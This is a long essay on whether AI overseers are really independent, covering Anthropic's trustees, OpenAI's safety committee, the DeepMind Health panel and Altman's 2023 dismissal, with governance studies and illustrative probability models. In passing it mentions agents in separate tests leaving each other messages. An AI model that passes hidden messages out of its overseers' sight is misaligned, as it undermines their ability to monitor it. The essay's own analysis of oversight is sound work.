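| Zach Robinson | 2023 to about January 2026 | Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good |
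| Neil Buddy Shah | Since 2023 | Global health |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | National security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Law and international affairs |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economics and central banking |
| Chris Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Astrophysics |

Christiano was the only trustee whose main work was technical research on AI safety, and nobody with that background has replaced him. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the fields in which it intends trustees to have expertise. Three months earlier, it had listed the experience of the trustees then serving as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

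Overseers who are generalists may be more likely to defer, because they have to rely on somebody else's technical judgment, and Kwak's three channels all affect whom they trust. They may also find it hard to turn a broad concern for humanity into an objection to a particular test.

Newcomers, however, may be less attached to the frontier argument. Concern about AI risk was common in effective altruism long before most economists or astronomers took an interest, and some of the people who shared that concern went on to found or fund AI companies. An outsider may ask why a month's delay would be so terrible, a question that people who have discussed AI races for fifteen years might regard as settled. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of following the evidence when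 it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, which suggests that the company was not looking for someone who would simply agree.

But outsiders can bring their own version of the frontier argument. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between nations and that the Trust needed people who understood this. A trustee who sees AI mainly as a contest between countries may worry more about hostile governments than careless companies, but could still conclude that slowing down is the greater danger. If shown the test results, a physicist who has never thought much about either might be easier to persuade that a model needs another month of testing.

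## Reputation and later careers

It would embarrass Ben Bernanke if Anthropic released a disastrous model while he was a trustee. Economists have long used the risk of such embarrassment to explain why outside directors, who may own few shares, check executives at all. In 1980 Eugene Fama likened outside directors to referees, who must keep a reputation for good judgment if they want more work. In 1983 he and Michael Jensen argued that directors use their seats to advertise their skill at controlling decisions, and that these signals are "credible when the direct payments to outside directors are small" (quoted in Jiang, Wan and Zhao, *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, 2016).

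A good reputation motivates people only if someone rewards it. A reputation for strictness, for example, helps a house inspector with buyers but not with the estate agents who make the referrals. So on this theory, an overseer with no shares and a modest fee, who gains mostly reputation from the job, should be unusually trustworthy only if someone rewards that reputation.

### Which reputation pays

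In *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, Levit and Malenko (2014) model two companies, each with its own board. The directors vote on whether to shift control of their company from its managers to its shareholders, for instance by separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair. Outsiders see the result but not the individual votes. A seat may later open at the other company, and whoever controls that company, shareholders or managers, fills it with a director who seems friendly to their side.

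Let α be the value of another seat to a director, δ the chance that one opens, K the number of directors on each board, and τ the chance that shareholders control the other company. A reputation for siding with shareholders is then worth more than a reputation for siding with managers by

(αδ/K) × (2τ − 1).

This is positive only if τ is above one half. If managers control most companies, an ambitious director does better by leaving them alone.

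Each director's vote also affects what will benefit other directors, since a company that shareholders control becomes one more company that rewards toughness. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, and caring more about reputation reinforces whichever level of oversight already prevails, strong or weak. In Levit and Malenko's numerical example, each board has nine directors. When α, the weight directors put on reputation, is 5, there is only one possible outcome, in which shareholders control each company about 35 per cent of the time. When α is 50, there are three possible outcomes. Shareholders almost always control the companies in one of them and almost never in another, although the directors have the same preferences in both.

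Lel and Miller (2015) tested the idea across countries. In countries with strong investor protection, directors with a shareholder-friendly reputation gained seats at other companies, but the same reputation hurt their prospects where protection was weak and managers probably controlled the boards. Fama was therefore right about some labour markets and wrong about others, so whether his argument applies to AI overseers depends on which kind they are in.

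### A trustee's next job

Suppose a trustee with no shares thinks a release is too risky and knows that management will resent an objection. There is an even chance that an attractive post will open in the next few years, which the trustee values at $200,000, counting prestige and interest as well as pay. People who want tough overseers make some of these appointments, perhaps at a government testing institute or a foundation concerned about AI. AI executives, or people who depend on them, make the others and want somebody easy to work with. For simplicity, the trustee gets the post if their reputation suits whoever makes the appointment.

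| Chance that whoever fills the post wants a tough overseer | Expected value after objecting | Expected value after keeping quiet | Effect of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | $30,000 | $70,000 | −$40,000 |
| 50 per cent | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| 60 per cent | $60,000 | $40,000 | +$20,000 |

In the first row, the trustee loses as much by objecting as an investor with $4 million of shares would lose if the delay cut the share price by 1 per cent. The trustee is financially disinterested but has the same incentive as the investor not to object. In the last row, a trustee might object to a release they think is fine. Levit and Malenko found a similar distortion, in which directors give shareholders more control than is good for the company because they want to look tough.

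Few overseers do sums like these, and a decent one would be ashamed to. But people notice which of their colleagues get invited back.

Nobody knows which row of the table best describes AI. Paul Christiano left the Trust for a government institute, and OpenAI's nonprofit later put him on its safety committee, so a reputation for worrying about AI did him no obvious harm. However, he earned that reputation through research and public statements, since outsiders don't know how he acted as a trustee.

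Levit and Malenko assume that shareholders and managers see the same evidence about a director. But when an AI trustee objects to a release in a private meeting, the executives hear the objection and may mention it to their friends, while an official who might have admired it never learns of it. The objection can therefore make the trustee seem difficult to people in the industry without making them seem brave to anyone outside it.

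Publishing dissent would reach the missing audience, but in the model it also makes directors more reluctant to oppose managers if those managers control appointments. Levit and Malenko suggest that a 2004 American rule requiring companies to disclose when a director left over a disagreement could have backfired in this way. The danger is probably smaller for a trustee whose own management already knows about the objection, though publication would also reveal it to executives at other AI companies.

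### Vouching for the company

When Kanika Bahl left the Trust in January 2026, she said she had been impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety, according to Anthropic. In the same announcement, Neil Buddy Shah said that directors the trustees had appointed, such as Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, had strengthened the company's governance. Anyone who has praised a company in this way will look foolish if it turns out to be unsafe. Trustees who wanted to remove Hastings would also have to explain why they had praised him.

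An overseer whose reputation is tied to the company has a strong incentive to find a dangerous flaw before a model is released and get it fixed, which serves the public. A flaw discovered after release is partly the overseer's own mistake, so the incentive can reverse.

Suppose a trustee who has vouched for a model learns that it has a serious flaw, and there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders will discover both the flaw and the trustee's knowledge of it. Admitting the flaw would certainly be embarrassing, but being exposed after keeping quiet would be worse. If exposure would be three times as embarrassing as admission, the expected embarrassment of silence is only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times that of admission, so a trustee who cared only about avoiding embarrassment would keep quiet. Such a trustee would speak up only if exposure were more than five times as embarrassing as admission, or more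 than twice as embarrassing if the chance of exposure rose to 50 per cent. Outside evaluators and talkative employees can therefore make trustees more candid by raising the chance of exposure, even if the trustees never meet them.

Overseers can also protect their reputations by resigning. Yang, in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, finds that resignations increased after a new Chinese securities law sharply raised the fines for directors who failed to detect false financial reports. The increase was greater at companies more likely to misreport and among directors with more reputation to lose. Many of these directors had first voted against proposals about financial reporting, so an attentive investor could have noticed signs of a problem. A trustee who objected in private and then left with a polite statement would give no such sign. Nothing public suggests that any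 of Anthropic's former trustees did this, but to outsiders it would look like a routine departure.

### Dissent on Chinese boards

There is little direct evidence on how dissent affects a director's career, because companies in most countries keep directors' votes secret. China has required listed companies to publish them since 2004. Jiang and colleagues collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director had abstained or voted against. Such dissent occurred at about 0.6 per cent of board meetings, and usually only one director dissented.

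The study mainly compares directors who voted on the same proposal, and so were looking at the same company in the same year. Directors with more seats on other boards or more mentions in major newspapers were more likely to dissent, as Fama would have expected. Directors who had social ties to the company's leaders or ran companies of their own were less likely to dissent.

Companies were less likely to reappoint directors who had dissented (44.6 per cent, against 55.6 per cent of other directors), and dissenters were more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7 per cent against 7.1 per cent). Directors apparently anticipated this. Chinese rules allow only two terms, and first-term directors, who could still hope for a second, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues on the same board.

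But dissenters also did better elsewhere. Over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board, or about one extra seat for every seven dissenters. The gain went mainly to little-known directors. Dissent also seems to have reduced directors' risk of punishment when regulators penalised a company. The rewards and costs were roughly equal, which suggests that the market doesn't reliably reward or punish tough directors.

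Management prevailed on 92 per cent of the disputed proposals, but the dissent still mattered because outsiders learned of it. Share prices fell by 2 to 2.6 per cent on average around the announcement, banks later lent the companies less, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. These consequences do not follow when an Anthropic trustee loses an argument in a private meeting.

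The career rewards may not carry over to AI companies either. Only 14 per cent of the Chinese independent directors were executives of other companies, compared with about half in the United States, and Jiang and colleagues inferred that chief executives had less influence over directors' careers in China. Even in China, the rewards are disputed. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, which examined directors' written opinions instead of their votes, found that vigilant directors were not rewarded in the long run. It suggests that companies may prefer lax directors, since controlling shareholders often decide who sits on a board. Levit and Malenko's model makes a similar prediction.

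The Chinese figures support only half of the hopeful view that a trustee like Bernanke, who has a Nobel Prize and doesn't need another job, is free to annoy anybody. Famous directors dissented more, but older directors dissented less, and the effect of age was largest among the famous. Among directors whom newspapers had mentioned, being ten years older roughly halved the chance of dissent. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people near the end of a career have less use for a reputation. The typical director in the study was 48, so the figure may not hold for a former Federal Reserve chairman in his seventies. Still, a trustee with nothing to gain from management may also gain little by opposing it.

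### Officials who join the other side

Many lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, later work for firms that defend companies against it. The prospect of such a job could make them lenient towards companies while they are still at the SEC. It could also make them aggressive, because defence firms want lawyers who know how a strong SEC case works, and bringing such cases is a good way to prove that knowledge.

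deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, as The New York Times reported of an early version. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). They were readier to refer cases to criminal prosecutors or to name the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole the evidence favoured the theory that ambitious lawyers show off their skill, though deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency too.

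This is good evidence against assuming that anyone who later joins an industry was soft on it, but weaker evidence that the prospect of an industry job does no harm. A lawyer who stayed at the SEC may have hoped for the same jobs as one who left. If that hope made both of them a little lenient, comparing them would not reveal it. Hayes (2015) examined how the study measured the incentives created by later jobs, which is the hard part of any such test, in a published discussion of it.

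SEC lawyers could also join firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. An article in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, traced lawyers who had worked in the SEC's enforcement division in 2015 and found none who had left for traditional work of that kind. The article suggests that this may be an example of cultural capture rather than an exchange of favours. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research inconclusive on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC.

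Among AI overseers, evaluators are the closest match to the SEC's lawyers. An AI company that hires an evaluator wants someone who can break models, so an evaluator who wants such a job has reason to find as many flaws as possible. A company that hires a former trustee, by contrast, is probably paying for judgment, contacts and standing with governments, none of which a trustee can demonstrate by blocking a release.

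### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and planned to return to Stanford in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said that he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, and that the trustees would choose a successor under their normal process.

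In his new job, Cuéllar manages Anthropic's relations with the US government and other countries. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). As a trustee, he had helped choose directors whose duties included supervising her.

Anthropic said it wanted a consensus builder with wide experience of government and knowledge of AI. This is easy to believe, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted its technology and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its best models to foreigners. Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who had worked for three presidential administrations, would have been an obvious candidate even without any connection to the Trust. He had also co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that places duties on large AI developers. This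 hardly made him an adversary of Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, but it suggests that he favors some regulation of AI companies.

Anthropic has not said when it first discussed the job with Cuéllar, or whether he withdrew from any of the Trust's business in the meantime. Its announcement and Dastin's report contain no mention of a recusal, and the company declined to make him available for an interview. There may have been no decision for him to withdraw from, and organisations often handle recusals without announcing them. But the trustees did have a board seat to fill, because Kreps's fell vacant in May and they had not filled it when Cuéllar left.

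If the discussions began while he was still an active trustee, he had a motive to stay on good terms with management and an opportunity to act on it, though no public evidence shows that he did. His plans for Stanford suggest that in January he did not expect to join the company, so he probably did not take the seat as a route to the job.

However Cuéllar behaved, other trustees now know that a trustee can become an Anthropic executive within the year. Such posts at AI companies usually come with shares, so a trustee who can't own any while serving can still hope to own some later, unless a waiting period or other rule prevents it. Bernanke and Shah may have no interest in working for Anthropic, but a younger trustee with a less secure career might. That trustee would have a reason to seem agreeable, and a statement of current shareholdings wouldn't reveal it.

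### Christopher Stubbs

Christopher Stubbs moved from a customer of Anthropic to the Trust that oversees it. On 1 October 2026, the dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced that Stubbs was stepping down as the faculty's senior adviser on generative AI, the role in which he had helped it get access to Claude. Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust on 21 October.

Very little supports the suspicion that the seat was Stubbs's reward for bringing in a customer. Claude was one of several models that Stubbs helped to obtain, and a university that wanted good AI models in 2026 would have considered Claude no matter who was advising it. The choice was also the trustees' to make, and Kahn reports that Shah explained it by citing Stubbs's experience leading large scientific projects across universities, government and national laboratories.

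Only the timing is unusual, and it can be read more charitably. Someone about to join the Trust should stop advising a university on which AI companies to deal with, and Stubbs may have left the Harvard role for that reason. Neither he nor Harvard has said so publicly, and nobody has said when he and the trustees began talking.

He has kept some of this work and remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard said in September that it would put $150 million into research and infrastructure, partly to widen access to commercial AI models. If the committee discusses which models to buy, Stubbs will have a conflict of interest, and the obvious remedy is recusal. No recusal is on record at Harvard or at the Trust. The conflict would mainly affect Harvard, which might get worse advice about what to buy. The risk for the Trust is that Stubbs has in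 effect recommended Claude to his colleagues and would find it awkward to tell them later that its maker was being reckless. By early December he had been a trustee for about six weeks, and no decision he has made as a trustee is public.

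## Part-time overseers with few staff

Stubbs has a full-time job at Harvard and, as Kahn notes, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Two of the other three trustees run organisations. People this busy may feel no loyalty to Anthropic's executives and want nothing from them, but still accept what the executives tell them because they have no time to check it.

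In the hacking example, a manager condensed twelve test reports into two pages. Suppose the committee's members can get the full reports, but each takes four hours to read properly and a member has eight hours to spare, enough for two of the twelve. If one report contains a serious problem, a member who chooses at random has a one in six chance of reading it, whether they like or dislike the chief executive. Otherwise the member has to rely on the summary.

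Overseers mostly read what is on the agenda, which management usually helps to write. A problem that management has missed, or would rather not discuss, is therefore less likely to get any of their limited time. Having little time also means that overseers learn of problems late. If a committee meets every three months and hears of problems only at its meetings, it will learn of a typical problem about six weeks after it arises. At OpenAI, only 19 days passed between responders linking suspicious activity to the company's hacking tests and Hugging Face disclosing the break-in.

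### How many hours a committee has

Four committee members who each work 250 hours a year provide 1,000 hours in total, about half of one full-time job. Four is the median size of the main board committees at listed American companies, according to *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025). The 250-hour figure is now slightly low, as Sikora, who works for an association of company directors, reports that independent directors' annual hours rose from under 250 to over 300 in a decade.

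Spencer Stuart's *Director pulse survey time commitment* put the average time commitment for directors of public companies at 321 hours, though only 95 directors answered that part of the survey. Spencer Stuart's *Director pulse survey time commitment 2024* put the average at 242 hours.

All these figures cover a director's whole job, including executive pay, strategy and travel to meetings, so the time left for any one committee is much smaller. Audit committees took the most time in the first Spencer Stuart survey, but only 43 per cent of public-company directors spent six hours a month or more on them.

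| Hours from each member | Total from four members in a year | Share of a full-time job (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 242 a year on all board work (Spencer Stuart, 2024) | 968 | 48 per cent |
| 300 a year on all board work (Sikora) | 1,200 | 60 per cent |
| 321 a year on all board work (Spencer Stuart, smaller survey) | 1,284 | 64 per cent |
| 6 a month on one committee | 288 | 14 per cent |

The last row, about seven weeks of one person's work, is probably the most representative of an ordinary committee. A committee that reviews dangerous technology may well spend more time.

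OpenAI has not said how many models or reports its Safety and Security Committee reviews in a year, so any comparison with the committee's workload is rough. The company's newsroom page *Safety* listed three posts between 30 October and 9 November 2026, on protections for teenagers, a cybersecurity model and a tool for stopping AI workloads. Two more long posts on safety followed by 18 November. Five posts in 20 days is about 90 a year. If a committee of four looked into every post at that rate, each member would have about 50 minutes per post by the figure in the last row, and a little over three hours by Sikora's.

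The committee doesn't need to study every blog post, and that November may have been unusually busy. But the test results behind a post would take far longer to read than the post itself.

Overseers could work more hours, but Sikora warns that directors who give a company much more time start to raise doubts about their independence. Someone who spends three days a week at a company and is paid accordingly begins to look like an employee.

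### Research on overloaded boards

Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus reviewed almost 300 research articles for *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016). They concluded that boards of most large companies are unlikely to be able to monitor managers continuously, even if the directors are qualified and motivated. They suggested that some companies may be "too big to monitor" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Corporate boards stop expecting the impossible*, 2016).

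*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016) summarises ten obstacles. Some concern the directors, who have demanding jobs elsewhere, often in unrelated industries. Others concern the board, which may be large, meet rarely, or habitually defer to a powerful chief executive. The last two are the company's size and complexity. The article's example is General Electric, which in 2015 had revenues of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aviation to water treatment. Its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year, and giving up their shares would not have helped them understand the company any better.

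Boivie and his co-authors think boards do better at short, occasional tasks, such as replacing a chief executive or judging an acquisition. Deciding whether to release a major model is a similar task, and a committee could set aside a week for it. But watching what models do in internal tests, where the Hugging Face incident began, is continuous work. Release decisions are no longer occasional either if a company releases a new model every month.

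Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani measured the effect of overload in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), a study of 508 large American companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and less likely to replace their chief executives after poor results. Boards that were independent but busy were indistinguishable from boards dominated by insiders in how readily they replaced a chief executive after poor results.

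However, Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard found in 2003 that directors with several seats did not shirk committee work, and that their companies were no more likely to face lawsuits for securities fraud. The number of seats is also a crude measure of how much time a director has. A retired executive with three directorships may have more free time than a trustee like Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a large health charity.

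Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue that a director needs four qualities to monitor a company well: independence, expertise in the matter at hand, enough time and attention, and motivation. On their theory, a board needs at least one director who has all four. Three directors who each lack a different quality cannot substitute for that director, because the one who has time to read a report may not be the one who can understand it. Having no financial stake in the company contributes only to independence, and only in part.

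### What OpenAI's committee has to work with

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, so what they can check depends heavily on who works for them. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company must give the OpenAI Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not published the separate contract that sets out the details.

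As of September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive. The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to supply resources.

This does not show that the committee has no staff. It may well borrow OpenAI employees, which would satisfy the agreements and might work well for routine questions. But a borrowed employee would be checking the work of colleagues, and perhaps of the boss who decides whether they get promoted. The committee would have more staff time but not much more independence from management.

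Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't settle whether the nonprofit has staff who help with oversight. Still, a chair who thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants seems less likely to press for investigators.

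Little new evidence has appeared since September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the restructuring, repeats the doubts about the committee's resources but gives no figures for its staff or budget. OpenAI agreed to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain had asked it to state in the first report how much money, how many staff and what access to OpenAI's technology the committee receives. The restructuring's first anniversary passed on 28 October, and no such report appears to be public as of early December.

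Christiano's arrival in September gave the committee expertise it surely needed, but one more part-time director adds perhaps 300 hours a year. More help may come from outside. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, would begin assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They could spend many more hours checking than the committee can. Nothing public shows that the committee directs their work, so they are better seen as people it could consult than as its staff.

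The shortage may soon get worse. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. A company that did so could run far more experiments each week, while its part-time overseers would have no more time to review them. Overseers can use AI to read for them, which is presumably why Not For Private Gain asked about access to OpenAI's technology. But a committee that relied on OpenAI's model to find that model's faults would be wise to check the results with another company's model.

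### What Anthropic's trustees have to work with

Anthropic's trustees could presumably use their right to request resources to get a lawyer or a machine-learning researcher. Morley and colleagues don't mention the trustees having their own staff, advisers or fixed budget. They do mention a sixth, administrative trustee, but it is a Delaware trust institution with the narrow job of keeping the arrangement under Delaware law.

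The public record does not show how many hours the trustees work, how often they meet, or whether they have ever asked for money. They may have everything they need, but a right to request resources is less useful than a budget, because the trustees have to tell the company what they want. If they suspected an executive of misleading them and wanted an expert to investigate, the company would be among the first to know.

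The trustees need less time than OpenAI's committee, which reviews models, because their main job is to choose directors. Still, finding a good director is laborious enough that large companies pay recruiters to do it. The trustees' delay in filling their empty board seat may therefore reflect a lack of time as much as a lack of will. There is also a vacancy among the trustees, so together they have a fifth less time than the Trust's designers intended.

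### The DeepMind Health reviewers

An earlier group of overseers, the independent reviewers of DeepMind Health, had almost everything that Anthropic's trustees are not known to have. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to work with Britain's National Health Service. Its first product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to sudden kidney damage. DeepMind appointed the nine reviewers because the unit handled patients' records and the company was tied to Google.

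Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, picked the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel himself, although he had worked with none of them before. He wrote that he wanted people who could be "angry and critical". They received no pay and signed no secrecy agreement, though Suleyman admitted that his lawyers had taken some convincing about the latter. According to the panel's first annual report (2017), it had its own secretariat and £50,000 a year, which it could spend on any expert without DeepMind's approval. It spent £59,315, and DeepMind covered the difference. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

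The panel used the money to get information that DeepMind had not selected. It commissioned tests of the unit's data centre and app, which found minor security weaknesses. It also commissioned a review of how people used Streams, which found that clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves, and paid for a legal opinion on the unit's use of records from the Royal Free, a London hospital. The panel criticised the original agreement with the hospital as unclear, but DeepMind had corrected this before the report appeared. The day before publication, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law by handing over patients' details to test the app.

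The panel could not have prevented that breach, since the work with the hospital began before the panel existed. But it was short of time from the start. Its members wrote that they could not scrutinise everything, and they put off studying the unit's business model for a year. They called the unpaid workload unsustainable, especially for reviewers whose employers would not donate their time. One of them conceded in Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* that the panel had never discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed, although no rule prevented the panel from asking.

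The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), contains a small example of deference. The panel had paid for a security check in its first year. DeepMind Health reviewed the weaknesses internally and replied that its design already reduced the risk, though several fixes were still only planned. In its second year, the panel took the company's word, writing that the company had dealt with the issues and that another security audit was unnecessary that year. This was probably sensible, because the weaknesses were minor and the panel had other uses for the money.

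That year DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year. The new terms also gave a DeepMind executive the final decision on new reviewers, and required the panel to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. The payment eased the reviewers' shortage of time, but the other terms made the panel somewhat more dependent on the company.

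In June 2018 the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break its promises. It recommended finding a way to make those promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Google then disbanded the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British unit did not suit a global business. The panel had publicly identified the right danger in good time, but it had no power to do anything about it.

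### Demanding proof instead of investigating

A small committee can avoid much of this work by requiring the company to prove that a model is safe. Finding out whether a model can break into a hospital network takes weeks, but the committee can write "no release until two outside teams have repeated the test" in a minute. Management then has to get the testing done and deal with any delay.

OpenAI endorsed something similar in September 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The Safety and Security Committee may already work partly in this way when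 it delays a model by requesting more data, since requesting data takes far less time than producing it.

Someone still has to check the company's safety case, which the company itself would write. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for models in research, in use by staff and after public release, so a full safety case would be long. Suppose it makes 40 factual claims and the committee has time to check four, chosen at random. If ten of the claims are false, the committee has a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to expose a company that is careless or dishonest throughout than to find a single bad mistake in honest work. Starting with the claims that would be most dangerous if false improves the odds, but the committee needs expertise to identify them.

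Conditions also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Before May 2026, an overseer at OpenAI probably would not have demanded proof that agents in separate tests were not leaving each other messages. Standards can also become mere paperwork if nobody checks the answers. The DeepMind panel moved toward setting conditions in its second year, with 12 principles on topics such as privacy, security and reasonable profit. It planned to ask the company to assess itself against them every year and to use the answers in its own investigations, but the panel ended before anyone could see how well this worked.

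The method suits OpenAI's committee better than Anthropic's trustees, because the committee can halt a release until the proof arrives. The trustees could use a version of it when they choose directors, by asking candidates what evidence they would want to see before voting for a risky release. That would take an hour, and the trustees could hold the director to the answer a year later.

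## Is having no financial stake necessary or sufficient for independence?

A trustee can fail to stop a dangerous release despite having a good staff, plenty of time and no shares. A director with $10 million of shares can still vote against one. Anthropic's rule that trustees hold no stake could therefore exclude people who would act independently, do far too little to ensure independence, or both.

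Having no financial stake is necessary for independence if nobody with a stake can be independent, and sufficient if everybody without one is independent. A licence, for example, is necessary for driving legally but not sufficient, because a licensed driver who speeds still breaks the law.

A single counterexample refutes either claim if the claim is read strictly. A house inspector who reported damp despite owning part of the estate agency selling the house would show that having no financial stake is not necessary for independence. The New York Fed's examiners could not own bank shares but often deferred to banks anyway, which is good evidence that having no stake is not sufficient. People who design oversight also want to know how much difference a ban on shares makes, and what else an overseer needs for the ban to make any difference.

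### Multiplying the four steps

To check management, an overseer has to learn of a problem, judge it serious, be willing to act, and make the action hold. Let L be the chance that the overseer learns of a dangerous release in time. J is the chance that they judge it serious once they have learned of it, W the chance that they are willing to act once they have judged it serious, and H the chance that their action holds once they have taken it. The chance that the overseer checks management when they should is then

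L × J × W × H.

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer with shares has L = 0.5, J = 0.6, W = 0.5 and H = 0.8. None of these values is very low, but their product is 0.12, so this overseer would stop about one dangerous release in eight.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| The overseer gives up the shares, and willingness rises to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.216 |
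| The overseer keeps the shares but gets better information | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.216 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.389 |

Giving up the shares is well worth it because it nearly doubles the chance of a check. Better information raises the chance by exactly as much, because L and W started at the same value. Even if W were 1, the product would be only 0.24, so an overseer whom nothing could tempt or frighten would still fail to check about three in four dangerous releases.

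This calculation may understate the benefit of having no financial stake, because it includes only the effect of shares on willingness. If shares also bias judgment, giving them up might also raise J from 0.6 to 0.75, and the chance of a check would rise to 0.27.

The multiplication is exact if each chance is conditional on the steps before it, but the other factors may not stay fixed when one changes. If management shares less with an overseer who has become more willing to act, L might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the chance of a check would be 0.13, barely higher than at the start. If the overseer instead starts asking more questions, L might rise to 0.7 and the chance of a check to 0.30.

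The product also leaves out false alarms. An overseer who blocked every release would score well on judgment and willingness, even though many of the blocked releases might be safe. It leaves out deterrence too, since executives who expect an objection may never propose a risky release.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's old board is the obvious test of whether having no financial stake is sufficient for independence, because most of the directors who acted had no shares and they had complete legal control. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo held no equity, but the fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, did. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, was not at the meeting. He lost that position and resigned as the company's president the same day.

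Whatever Altman had or had not told them, the directors thought they knew enough, judged the matter serious and were willing to act. Their decision lasted less than five days. Fan and Nguyen write that by Saturday, sources were reporting that the directors wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Monday, OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, announced that the two men would lead a new Microsoft research lab.

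That day nearly 670 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and the total later passed 700. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody, which made the threat believable. The signatories, who included several executives, told the directors to resign and asked for two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Taylor became chair of the new board, so OpenAI's management and staff had in effect nominated the head of the board that oversaw them.

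OpenAI's staff had money at stake when the board dismissed Sam Altman. The company was about to let employees sell some of their holdings at a price that valued it at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. The directors had no equity, but they could not run the company without people who did, and a ban on equity for overseers does not change that dependence.

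Employees had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many admired Altman, the directors had told them very little about their reasons for firing him, and refusing to sign when nearly all your colleagues have signed is uncomfortable. Employees could also sign while believing the directors' complaints. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed the letter, but according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had created chaos and had at times deceived her and others. She may have thought both that Altman was a difficult chief executive and that OpenAI would collapse without him.

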